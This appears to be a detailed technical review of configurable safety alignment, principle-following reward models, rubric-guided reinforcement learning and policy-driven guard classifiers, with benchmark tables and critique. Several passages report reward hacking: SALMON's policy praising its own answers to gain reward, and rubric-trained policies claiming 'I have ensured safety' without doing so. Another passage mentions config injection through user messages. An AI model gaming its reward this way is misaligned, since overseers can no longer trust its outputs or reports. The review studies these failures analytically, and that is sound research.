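The main test has eight configs. Five use categories from training, and the other three each allow a held-out category: drugs, sexual misconduct, or weapons together with violence. GPT-4o judged the answers. In the table, "safe" is the percentage of answers that were helpful and obeyed the config, and "unsafe" is the percentage that were helpful but broke it. A filter substitutes a refusal for any answer it labels unsafe.

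| Llama 3.1 8B model and method | Seen: score | Safe | Unsafe | Unseen: score | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Instruct**, config in prompt | 0.182 | 23.7 | 2.0 | 0.091 | 14.7 | 2.9 |
| with five examples | 0.217 | 28.6 | 1.8 | 0.141 | 20.2 | 3.0 |
| filtered by itself | 0.171 | 21.9 | 1.6 | 0.095 | 13.4 | 1.5 |
| filtered by GPT-4o | 0.201 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.119 | 14.7 | 0.0 |
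| CoSAlign, fine-tuning only | 0.238 | 47.5 | 17.2 | 0.189 | 40.4 | 15.8 |
| CoSAlign | 0.408 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 0.293 | 42.8 | 8.0 |
| CoSAlign, filtered by itself | 0.368 | 45.5 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 36.6 | 4.0 |
| CoSAlign, filtered by GPT-4o | 0.454 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 0.364 | 42.8 | 0.0 |
| **Fine-tuned only**, config in prompt | 0.165 | 38.3 | 17.9 | 0.108 | 28.5 | 14.8 |
| with five examples | 0.215 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 0.152 | 30.2 | 10.4 |
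| filtered by itself | 0.164 | 36.3 | 16.1 | 0.113 | 27.1 | 13.0 |
| filtered by GPT-4o | 0.306 | 38.3 | 0.0 | 0.230 | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| CoSAlign | 0.352 | 47.6 | 6.0 | 0.236 | 35.7 | 5.4 |
| **Safety training removed**, config in prompt | −0.094 | 15.8 | 34.3 | −0.120 | 10.5 | 31.9 |
| with five examples | −0.059 | 18.1 | 30.9 | −0.082 | 13.2 | 31.4 |
| filtered by itself | −0.094 | 15.8 | 34.3 | −0.120 | 10.5 | 31.9 |
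| filtered by GPT-4o | 0.080 | 15.8 | 0.0 | 0.051 | 10.5 | 0.0 |

CoSAlign scores lower on unseen configs than on seen ones, but so does almost every other method, which suggests that the unseen part of the test is harder. About 32% of the prompts for unseen configs ask for a mixture of allowed and disallowed content, against 17% for seen configs. A more useful measure is CoSAlign's gain over the same model with only the config in its prompt. For the Instruct model, the gain is 0.226 on seen configs and 0.202 on unseen ones, so about 90% of it carries over. For the model that had only supervised fine-tuning, the gain falls from 0.187 to 0.128, so about two-thirds carries over.

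The results suggest that CoSAlign taught the model to better distinguish allowed from disallowed content, rather than just making it more willing to answer. Many training configs permit content that Llama normally refuses, so training could have made the model more permissive in general, which would improve its results on allowed prompts. But the model without safety training is even more permissive, and it scores below zero with the same configs. DPO also cut the share of helpful but unsafe answers on unseen configs from 15.8% to 8.0% while slightly raising the share of safe ones.

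Under the config that allows drugs, a model could still do well through a subtler shortcut, applying the config to familiar categories and answering anything about unfamiliar ones. This would work because every prompt disallowed under that config concerns financial crime, violence or privacy, all of which were in training. The other two configs do ban some held-out categories, and Zhang and colleagues report that when the config disallowed them, the model was less likely to produce held-out risks than familiar ones. So it wasn't answering every unfamiliar request. A flip test, with the same drug question under a config that allows drugs and one that bans them, would settle the matter more directly.

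Even a positive result would show only modest generalisation, because the unseen configs use the same templates as the training configs, with a new category name and definition. However, each one permits something that goes against the model's earlier safety training.

After this training, the average on four general benchmarks fell only from 75.2 to 74.3, and general safety barely changed. Using LoRA, which trains small adapters, for both stages gave 0.280 on seen configurations and 0.192 on unseen ones, well below full training.

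### Why examples in the prompt did not suffice

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the same control without training. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, five worked examples helped somewhat, but the gains from adding more stopped at around 15. The results for unseen configs are a little puzzling, because the paper describes drawing the examples from training data whose configs allow the same categories, and there should be no such examples for a held-out category.

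GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when the prompt included the config, and to 0.222 when it also included five examples. The 0.281 appears to be the score without any config, because 0.251 is exactly the average of the model's reported scores with one. If so, giving the model the rules made it less controllable, perhaps because a prompt full of definitions of crimes made it more cautious. Zhang and colleagues believe that OpenAI had trained this model to prioritise system prompts over users' messages, and they conclude that such training does not by itself teach a model to follow safety configs.

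Supervised fine-tuning on the CoSAlign data raised GPT-4o-mini's score on unseen configs from 0.212 to 0.289, but the rate of answers that were helpful but broke the config rose from 2.1% to 11.1%. OpenAI did not offer outside researchers DPO for this model, so the researchers could not add the DPO stage, which had reduced such answers for Llama.

### Configs written by people

CoSApien is a smaller, human-written benchmark created independently of the CoSAlign templates. Two professional red-teamers, who probe models for unsafe behaviour, drafted ten scenarios and reduced them to five. Each of the five has a detailed config and 40 prompts. The rules are much more specific than those in the training configs, which only list whole categories. For example, a model that has learned "violence is allowed" must also apply an exception for severed limbs.

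| Method | CoSA-Score | Helpful and safe | Helpful and unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned Llama, config and five examples | 0.363 | 64.5% | 23.5% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, filtered by itself | 0.402 | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, filtered by a person | 0.580 | 64.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama Instruct with CoSAlign | 0.597 | 77.0% | 8.0% |

One person judged all the answers, so there is no measure of agreement. The lead over human filtering is too small to matter on 200 prompts. The lead over five examples is large, but the two models have different starting points. CoSAlign began from Llama Instruct, and the table has no score for Llama Instruct with the config alone, so it can't show how much the training added.

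A later result raises doubts about the benchmark itself. In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on CoSApien, leaving out 21 prompts that mix allowed and disallowed content. Their configurable model scored 0.680. An earlier model from the same group, fixed in a single mode that answers every risky request with constructive guidance, scored 0.685. High scores on CoSApien are therefore weak evidence that a model follows the config, since a model with one behaviour for all topics can match one that adapts. Many of the prompts are harmless, such as a request for outfit designs in a fantasy game, and any helpful model earns points on these.

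### A test with randomised rules

Si and colleagues built a second test that is harder to pass with a fixed policy. They trained their model, PACT, from Qwen3-8B on about 573,000 examples. A user policy defines risk categories and assigns each one an action: comply, guide the user towards something constructive, or reject. PACT writes out which category a request belongs to and looks up the action before answering.

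The test has 5,361 requests in five risk categories that were not in PACT's training data. For each request, the researchers randomly set the action to "comply" or "guide". A model cannot tell from the request alone which action is correct, so it has to read the policy.

| Model | Told to comply | Told to guide | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier model, fixed constructive mode | 0.277 | 0.243 | 0.260 |
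| gpt-oss-120b | 0.486 | 0.309 | 0.398 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.541 | 0.309 | 0.425 |
| PACT | 0.885 | 0.228 | 0.557 |
| PACT without the written classification | – | – | 0.234 |

The fixed model tied with PACT on CoSApien but is far behind here. PACT's whole advantage comes from requests where the policy requires it to comply. With "guide", PACT scores a little below the others, but its score is still positive, and a model that complied with everything would have lost points there. This is better evidence of reading a new rule than anything in the Janus tests.

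The version in the last row, trained without the classification steps, scored 0.234, below gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with no training on these policies. Training on many policies evidently wasn't enough, and the gain depended on making the model name the category and look up the rule. PACT may therefore have partly learned a lookup procedure that works for any label. It still has to recognise an unfamiliar category from its definition, but the test requests may resemble the training requests in style, because the researchers' red-teaming model wrote all of the test requests and most of the training ones. The paper gives no score on this test for Qwen3-8B before training.

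### Who may write the rules

A model that follows any safety config will also follow a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues therefore want only authorised users, such as a game company's safety experts, to propose configs. The model's provider reviews the text, changes it if necessary, and returns an interface with the approved config built in. People who use the game company's tool cannot edit the config. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a user could try to slip a new config into an ordinary message, and they suggest adding training that gives system prompts priority.

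Si and colleagues also train a limit into the model. PACT first checks each request against a global policy, which covers dangers such as child exploitation and biological weapons, and consults the user's policy only if the request passes. The training data pair forbidden settings, such as "comply" for a global risk, with refusals. This protection is learned and can fail, although Si and colleagues call the global policy non-overridable. On the CoSApien requests that triggered the global policy, 83.3% of answers were safe.

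*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the reward model configurable instead of the policy model. The reward model learns to apply different safety guidelines, and its scores are then used to train a policy.

### Later training on preferences and values

Work on preferences since Janus has varied what is new at test time. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model to respect preferences that users had stated, and the improvement extended to longer conversations and to topics outside the training data. New topics bring new preferences, since what a user wants in food doesn't predict what they want in travel, so this is a fair test of new objectives of a familiar kind. The model also got better at following preferences that users had not stated, but its success depended on how users revealed them. After training,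 it respected preferences implied by a user's persona 55% of the time, but those implied by the user's choices only 14% of the time.

*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) uses each pair of answers twice, with the preference reversed. For example, a pair might contain a fragmented, absurd film review and a conventional one. The absurd review is preferred when the system prompt asks for absurdity, and the conventional one when it asks for plain convention. The Janus pairs are not reversed in this way, because each instruction contributes only one pair with one system message. Training on 900 examples raised the share of answers at the requested level from 60% to 83% for one 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, and four other models also improved. However, the test used the same four rubrics and three levels as the training, and only the writing tasks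 were new. The result therefore shows that reversed pairs teach a model to follow prompts it saw in training, but new prompts were not tested.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) applies the same idea to cultural values. In one training task, the model reads a description of one side of a value and chooses the option that matches it. Each question appears with each side's description and with the options in both orders, so the model can't fit the data by always choosing the same answer or the same position.

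Training a model on a wide range of tasks does not necessarily make it better than its pretrained version. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trained models on many tasks to make them more responsive to information in the prompt, then tested them on data from other sources. In 15 comparisons of multiple-choice accuracy, the trained models matched their pretrained versions in 10, did better in three and did worse in two. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did poorly on the same tests, so the method may mostly preserve an ability that other training damages.

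*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) measures how training a model on one value affects its adherence to others. The researchers take the values from a set based on a constitution, a written list of principles for a model's behaviour. They compute a matrix G(v1, v2), which gives the effect on value v2 of training on value v1, for four base models and for both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. They also try to predict these effects before training.

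This spillover between values can happen without the model reading a new description. Researchers testing models like Janus could use the matrix to pick held-out values that the training values barely affect.

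## Reward models that judge by a written principle

A reward model only has to recognise answers that fit a new description, which may be easier than writing them, as Janus and PACT must. To write for a six-year-old, a policy model must choose every word to suit the child, and habits from its earlier training affect each choice. A reward model with the principle "use words that a six-year-old knows" receives two finished answers and can reject one because it contains "chlorophyll catabolism", without needing the skill to write a better one.

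This advantage depends on the objective. If the principle is "prefer the answer with more mistakes", a writer can add errors on purpose, while a judge has to find errors that someone else made. Checking a long answer for accuracy can also take as much knowledge as writing it.

### From a judge to a trained policy model

The simplest way to use such a judge is best-of-n sampling. The policy model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one that scores highest under the new principle. No parameters change, so the combined system works zero-shot. But the reward model can only choose among answers the policy writes. If the principle is that a six-year-old should be able to follow the answer, and the policy never writes one that simple, best-of-n sampling can't produce one.

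Alternatively, the developer can train the policy model on the judge's scores. The developer fixes one new principle d* and uses reinforcement learning to maximise r(x, y, d*), with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

In this step, only the reward model applies the principle zero-shot, from its description alone. The policy model's parameters change over thousands of scored answers, and its own prompt need not contain d*. Afterwards it follows d* by default, and the next principle requires another training run. The developer avoids collecting comparisons and fitting a new reward model, but still has to train the policy.

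Most of the recent work described here uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) for the training. The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If the judge gives every answer in a group the same score, the group provides no signal for training the policy.

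This procedure can tolerate random errors by the judge. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 100 verdicts is right about 97% of the time, but consistent errors do not average out. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that faulty scoring only adds noise when the answers are fixed, whereas online training gives the policy an incentive to exploit any systematic fault.

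### SALMON

Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, used written principles to label preference data, but its reward model never received them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, put the principles into the reward model's input. They built the training data in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model writes two answers, A and B, to a prompt.
2. The same model reads one principle and chooses between the answers. The preference score is log P(A) − log P(B), averaged over both orders to reduce position bias.
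3. Each training example gets a random subset of the principles, some of them negated. The principle with the largest gap in preference scores decides the label.

Suppose A leads by 0.4 on concision and B leads by 1.5 on honesty. The label is then B. If the example contains the negated form of honesty instead, the label should switch to A. The reward model is therefore trained on the same two answers with opposite labels, so it can't fit both labels by scoring general quality. Gallego later applied the same idea to policy models by using reversed pairs.

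However, the labels are crude because each depends on only one principle. The data therefore don't show how to balance several principles. Some negated principles are also not true opposites of the originals. For example, the negated form of "concise" is an instruction to avoid addressing the question rather than to be long-winded.

During reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used a somewhat different set of principles and drew three at random for each prompt. In early runs, the policy model learned to score well without being useful. It gave high-level advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers, and added unrequested examples after solving maths problems. The usual remedy in RLHF is to collect new comparisons, but the researchers instead wrote a new principle against each behaviour and gave these to the same reward model. They report that this was markedly effective, which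 is early evidence that a reward model can apply a principle it was not trained on.

The paper's headline result is less relevant because it doesn't show how often the reward model judged correctly by a new principle. Dromedary-2, the policy model trained this way from LLaMA-2-70B, scored 7.4 on MT-Bench with 31 written principles and six worked examples. LLaMA-2-Chat-70B scored 6.9 after training on 1.4 million human comparisons. MT-Bench measures the policy's general quality, and Dromedary-2's training also included a bonus for length.

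### RewardAnything and its 200 principles

In *RewardAnything* (June 2025), Yu, Zeng and colleagues set out to measure that ability directly. They wrote 200 principles by hand in five categories: content, structure, tone, logic and style. One tone principle favours encouraging answers, and one style principle favours clear, concise language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept the other 50 for their benchmark, RABench.

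To make an example, they took a prompt and a principle and had ten language models answer the prompt, instructing each to follow the principle. In separate runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers, scoring them from 1 to 5 and ranking them. An algorithm then looked for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough judges agreed on, for instance three of the four. This sequence went at the top of the final ranking. In the published pseudocode, the remaining answers go below it, so an answer the judges disagreed on can finish last even if one of them ranked it near the top.

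The training set had about 4,000 such rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. For RABench, two people also checked each ranking, and the researchers kept it only if both found it valid. The two checkers agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. RABench has 1,002 rankings, or 31,806 pairs.

RewardAnything is built on Qwen3-8B. It receives a principle, a prompt and the whole list of answers, then writes its reasoning, a score for each answer and a ranking from best to worst. This listwise format can rank ten answers in one call to the model, whereas comparing every pair would take 45 calls.

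Yu and colleagues trained it with GRPO. Here the model's output is a judgment, and the training rewards judgments that match the key:

reward = 0.15 × format + 0.85 × accuracy

The format part checks that the output contains reasoning, is parseable by a program, covers the answers, and gives scores that agree with the ranking. The accuracy part gives partial credit for scores near the correct ones, compares the spread of the scores, and measures how well the rankings agree. It also penalises large mistakes more than small ones. If the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, it penalises swapping the top two answers more than swapping the bottom two.

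One of the paper's examples shows how far a principle can change a verdict. The user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation, and the principle is to use gentle teasing and humour.

| Answer | RewardAnything's score |
| --- | --- |
| Refuses plainly and lists legal ways to get one | 1 |
| Jokes about a plan, then advises against stealing | 5 |
| Jokes, then starts listing tools and steps | 2 |
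| Jokes, declines and offers legal alternatives | 4 |

A conventional reward model would probably have scored the plain refusal highly, so this ranking seems to depend on the principle. It also shows a risk in training. If a policy model had written these four answers, the group mean would be 3 and the standard deviation about 1.58. GRPO would give the plain refusal an advantage of −1.26 and the answer with the tools −0.63, so it would discourage the responsible answer twice as strongly as the harmful one. RewardAnything's instructions tell it not to endorse harmful content, but they place the principle above general preferences.

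### What the RABench score measures

The table shows pairwise accuracy on RABench, where guessing would score 50%. Each of the lower rows changes one part of RewardAnything's design.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| FsfairX, a conventional reward model | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, the backbone | 71.3% |
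| *RewardAnything without the format reward* | 78.5% |
| *with credit only for exact matches* | 78.2% |
| *without reasoning at test time* | 73.9% |
| *trained on pairs, not lists* | 73.2% |
| *without principles in training or testing* | 67.4% |
| *with supervised fine-tuning, not GRPO* | 62.3% |

The most informative row is the version without principles, which learned from the same rankings but never saw the principles behind them. It got 67.4% of the pairs right, so a model can get 17.4 of RewardAnything's 31.9 points above chance without knowing the objective. FsfairX, which was not trained to follow principles, scored higher than 67.4%.

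The way Yu and colleagues produced the answers probably explains this. Ten models, ranging from Gemma 3 with one billion parameters to GPT-4.1, all tried to follow the same principle. Stronger models tend to follow instructions better and write better, so a judge of general quality will often pick the answer that follows the principle best. A harder test would mix in answers that strong models wrote for other principles, as the Janus team did for its preference pairs.

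The remaining 14.5 points are good evidence that RewardAnything uses the principles, but weaker evidence that it can use any principle, because the same team wrote the training and test principles in the same five categories and held out no category. The test objectives are therefore new, but their categories all appeared in training. All of them concern the quality of a text, though the teasing principle shows that they can conflict with the usual standards for a careful answer.

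GPT-4.1 scored highest, but it was also one of the four language models whose rankings were used to set the correct answers. RewardAnything trained on rankings by the same four models, so some of its gain over Qwen3-8B may come from learning their scoring habits. Learning those habits was not enough by itself, since the version without principles scored below Qwen3-8B. But a high score shows agreement with the four models, and the human checkers only approved or rejected existing rankings. The 0.6-point gap between RewardAnything and GPT-4.1 means little because all the pairs come from just 50 principles.

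Supervised fine-tuning lowered the backbone's score by nine points. Yu and colleagues think it encouraged memorising. Another possibility is that the training data contained scores and rankings but no reasoning, and so taught the model to skip a step it needed. Reasoning added eight points to the finished model's score, and PACT also depended on writing out its classification before acting.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, test reward models in a way that gives them no advantage for favouring answers of higher general quality. They write four answers to a prompt in clearly different styles, then write four versions of the prompt, each of which makes a different answer the best one. For a question about armed robbery, the best answer to one version is a precise legal definition, and the best answer to another is an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. Since the answers stay the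 same, any fixed ranking of them gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best of four 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models tested reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on the best of four. A model that ignores the principle can get a similar pairwise score on RABench, but here that score shows real sensitivity to what the user wants. Best-of-four sampling would still fail about half the time. The user's wishes appear in the prompt rather than in a separate principle, and a model that had seen all four answers wrote the prompts, which may have made some matches easier. Even so, the best pairwise score came from a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so training on explicit principles isn't the only way to acquire some of this sensitivity.

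### How the wording of a principle matters

Yu and colleagues also tested RewardAnything on the hard part of RM-Bench, which pairs a short, correct answer with a longer, better-formatted, wrong one. It scored 82.5% when the principle was to judge correctness alone, and 81.6% when correctness came first and length was only a tie-breaker. Its score was notably lower when the principle gave length and accuracy equal weight.

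They conclude that a principle needs clear priorities. But the benchmark's key always marks the correct answer as better, while a principle that weights its criteria equally rates a short, correct answer no higher than a long, wrong one. Part of the drop may therefore come from reward models following a principle that disagrees with the key.

Their comparison of levels of detail is more useful. A principle that listed only two goals, accuracy and detail, could do worse than the principle "Good responses are preferred". Adding rules for handling conflicts between the goals gave the largest improvement.

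The paper claimed the best overall result on RM-Bench, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *RLBFF* that it averaged over individual samples, whereas the benchmark averages over domains. Correcting this lowered the score from 86.4% to 83.1%, below four other reward models in their comparison, two of which were their own.

### One new principle and 2,000 prompts

For the case study in *RewardAnything*, Yu and colleagues wrote a long safety principle that was not in their set of 200 and used it to train a policy model. The principle requires the model to refuse harmful requests gently and offer alternatives, and to answer safe requests that merely sound dangerous. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 prompts, with RewardAnything's scores as the only reward and no preference data for the new principle.

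They tested the trained model on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones. It refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the original Qwen3-8B, kept a high refusal rate on unsafe ones, and turned more of those refusals into constructive replies. GPT-4.1 also preferred its answers on MT-Bench. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, trained the same way but with a conventional Skywork reward model, did worse on these measures.

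This shows that a written principle can replace a new preference dataset, at least for an objective like this one. The text was new, but ordinary safety training already aims to make models refuse harmful requests and help with safe ones, so the objective was new mostly in how the model should refuse.

The comparison also can't isolate the principle's effect, because Skywork's reward model differs from RewardAnything in its training as well as its input. A better control would use RewardAnything with "Good responses are preferred" as the principle. Yu and colleagues also omit the simplest alternative, an untrained Qwen3-8B with the safety principle in its prompt. If it behaved similarly to the trained model, training on 2,000 prompts would mainly save space in the prompt. RewardAnything was trained on rankings from four models, including GPT-4.1, which was also the judge on MT-Bench.

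### When the judge writes the principles

In April 2025, two months before RewardAnything, Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek tested whether a judge does better with principles it writes for itself (*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, 2025). They used Chat Hard, a set of difficult answer pairs, and a set built from IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions.

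| Judge | Principles | Chat Hard | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |

Self-written principles made almost no difference except for Gemma on Chat Hard, where they added 4.9 points. Filtered principles helped in every case, but the filtering relied on knowing the correct verdicts, since it kept the principles that had led GPT-4o to them. The gains therefore show what well-chosen principles could add, but they don't indicate what a user could expect without knowing the answers. Even with filtered principles, GPT-4o improved by less than two points. Gemma's larger gain may be partly because GPT-4o wrote the filtered principles.

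Liu and colleagues then trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, to write better principles. For each prompt, it writes a set of principles, uses them to criticise the answers, and gives each answer a score from 1 to 10. When there are several answers, its reward is 1 if the answer marked best in the dataset gets the highest score, and −1 otherwise. At test time, the system repeats this process several times and adds up the scores, so that the totals reflect different sets of principles. A small additional model can identify poor judgments before the scores are added.

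DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles to reason about which answer people would prefer. It does not test unseen objectives, because it always measures success against the dataset's preferences. A user who wants the answer for the six-year-old cannot choose the principles. The main difference in RewardAnything is that the principle comes from outside the judge and can reverse the correct ranking.

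### Principles taken from human feedback

RLBFF (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), which NVIDIA released in September 2025, takes its principles from human feedback. Wang and colleagues started with about 41,000 prompts, each with two answers and written feedback from up to three annotators. DeepSeek-V3 extracted the principles behind the feedback, noted whether the answer met each one, and quoted the supporting passage. For example, if an annotator wrote that a program lacked comments, the principle could be "includes inline comments", marked "no".

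The researchers kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned something similar. This cut 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging those that overlapped between annotators. These include 1,414 distinct principles, about seven times as many as in RewardAnything. But 55% are single words such as "clarity", and the list can contain both "accuracy" and "accuracy of information", so the number of distinct standards must be considerably smaller.

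Their fastest reward model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, answers one question: does this answer meet this principle? The reward is

r(x, y, d) = log P(Yes | x, y, d) − log P(No | x, y, d)

If the model assigns 90% probability to "Yes" and 10% to "No", the reward is about 2.2. At 60% and 40%, it is about 0.4. The judgment takes a single token, and because the model judges one answer at a time, position bias can't arise. Classifiers that apply a written policy work in much the same way.

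To test it, Wang and colleagues released PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three people all agreed that one answer meets a principle and the other does not. These human labels are a clear improvement on RABench.

| Reward model | PrincipleBench |
| --- | --- |
| RLBFF, one-token version | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, conventional | 89.7% |
| Bradley-Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers | 89.5% |
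| RLBFF, reasoning version | 83.8% |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% |

The Bradley-Terry model scores general quality without being given a principle, yet it trails the best model by only 2.1 points, or about ten pairs. The gap is small because the seven principles concern faults such as wrong information, repetition and awkward phrasing, and an answer with one of these faults is usually the worse answer anyway. Clarity, accuracy and relevance are also the most common themes in RLBFF's training data, so PrincipleBench tests familiar principles on new answers rather than unseen objectives.

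RewardAnything's low score does not show that it fails to understand principles. It judges the answers together, so the benchmark counts a pair as correct only if it gives the right verdict in both orders. Random guessing would then score 25%, compared with 50% for a model that scores answers separately. Position bias also lowers its score. On JudgeBench, another benchmark of answer pairs, it was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second.

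Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models do badly on PrincipleBench because their training makes them focus on correctness. The detailed results don't fit this explanation well. RewardAnything scored 61.7% on accuracy but 82.1% on avoiding repetition, and RLBFF's own reasoning version did about as well on clarity as on accuracy.

An ablation gives better evidence that training on many principles is useful. Wang and colleagues trained one model on only the principle of helpfulness, and it scored 79.9% on RM-Bench and 71.4% on JudgeBench. A model trained on the full range of principles, but told to judge only "accuracy of information" at test time, scored 81.9% and 70.9%. The same model scored 83.6% and 76.3% when given a principle suited to each category of question. On JudgeBench, therefore, the choice of principle at test time made more difference than the variety of principles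 in training.

They also used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B. Each training prompt had its own principle, which the reward model saw and the policy model did not. On Arena Hard v2, a test of general quality, the score rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when the Bradley-Terry model supplied the rewards. Because the policy never saw the principles, it could not learn to follow a written one. It could only learn what tends to satisfy them for each kind of prompt. To make the policy itself adjustable, the developer would have to include the principles in its training prompts as well.

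### Rubrics in 2026

By 2026, much of this work had moved from single principles to rubrics. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the usual reward as a weighted sum of the judge's scores on separate criteria. Multi-objective training uses a similar sum, but rubric criteria are text, so the developer can add another without fitting a reward model to it. Many systems now generate a new rubric for every prompt. According to the survey, technical reports for models such as DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2 describe using criteria of this kind in training or data production, though often with few details.

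A judge that receives a new rubric for every prompt constantly has to apply criteria whose exact wording it has not seen. The survey sorts methods by where their criteria come from and how they change. It does not measure how a judge's accuracy falls as the criteria become less like those in training, though that would be a natural test. As of August 2026, it leaves a standard benchmark for controlled comparison to future work. It also describes policies that exploit the wording of a rubric, for instance by declaring "I have ensured safety" without doing anything to ensure it. In 2023, SALMON's policy model had similarly learned to praise itself.

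The vision-language system of Yu, Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing a judge on new criteria. Several frontier models scored answers against rubrics written for individual questions, and the researchers trained a smaller judge to reproduce the median verdicts. It reached 95.0% accuracy per criterion on held-out data. This figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. The untrained policy already averaged 0.82 out of 1 on one of the system's training sets, so a judge that always gave full credit would look fairly accurate on similar data. The training and test rubrics also came from the same process, so the new criteria may have been of the same kinds as those in training.

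Their system limits the judge's freedom as much as possible. Where a program can check a criterion, the language model only extracts the relevant value from the response, without seeing the correct answer, and the program compares that value with the correct answer. The judge decides only the criteria that need interpretation. A response that fails an essential criterion gets no credit for the optional ones. On three training sets, policies trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies trained with rewards based on checkable answers alone.

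*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) shows why the division is attractive. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which are applied first, and softer principles, which break ties. The hard rules tie on 41–42% of answer pairs. In October 2026, the average score on the principles favoured the better answer in only 58–59% of those ties, modestly better than chance. These are presumably the closest pairs, so a low figure is expected, but they are also the pairs that the written principles alone must decide.

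*AdaPRA* (2026), from the same month, extends the approach from single answers to long data-science tasks, where the judge assesses an agent's actions and the files it produces. It names RewardAnything as the closest earlier work on following new principles. Its judge, unlike RewardAnything's, can revise the rubrics it receives. This could help when a rubric omits something important, but the judge may then apply a different standard from the one the user wrote.

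## Testing whether a model reads the description

A model can satisfy a description without reading it. Janus scored almost as well without its system message, and a model not given the principles could achieve over half of RewardAnything's margin above chance on RABench. A better test is to change the description, keep everything else the same and check whether the model's behaviour changes correctly.

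The strictest version is the flip test, which keeps the content fixed and changes the description so that the correct verdict reverses. Suppose a chatbot tells a customer to spread fallen leaves on the flower beds. The correct verdict is "violation" under a policy that bans gardening advice and "no violation" under one that allows it. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it scores 50% on single items and 0% on pairs, where both verdicts must be correct.

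| Classifier | Single items right | Pairs right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the policy | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the policy in 60% of pairs, ignores it in the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Always follows the policy | 100% | 100% |

Every failed pair contains one or two errors, so if a classifier gets a share *a* of the items right, its share of correct pairs is between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. With an item accuracy of 80%, it could get anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs right. A classifier that flags whatever looks dangerous could score 80% on an ordinary test set, where the content isn't balanced in this way, and still get none of the pairs right.

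### Classifiers given a written policy

The flip test suits classifiers because they output a verdict. Companies run classifiers, often called guardrails or guard models, alongside a chatbot to catch answers that break the rules. Older ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard, learned to detect a fixed list of harms, which does not cover a rule such as "do not offer refunds". Such rules matter to businesses. Air Canada, for example, was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

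In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that takes the rules as text. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation in which a chatbot keeps or breaks the rules. GPT-4o then labelled the conversation one rule at a time, and the classifier learned to decide whether the conversation broke any rule in the whole policy.

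The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. Llama Guard 3 scored only 13.1% F1 on it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the classifier flags). The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard did better than GPT-4o-mini.

DynaBench therefore tests unseen rules, but it isn't a flip test. It pairs a fixed policy with some conversations that comply with it and others that break it, so only the content changes. A conversation in which a chatbot grants a customer's request after repeatedly refusing it may look like a violation under any policy. The training data have the same weakness. Each conversation comes with the policy it was written for, so training gave DynaGuard little evidence that the same behaviour is fine when no rule forbids it.

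### Removing the violated rule

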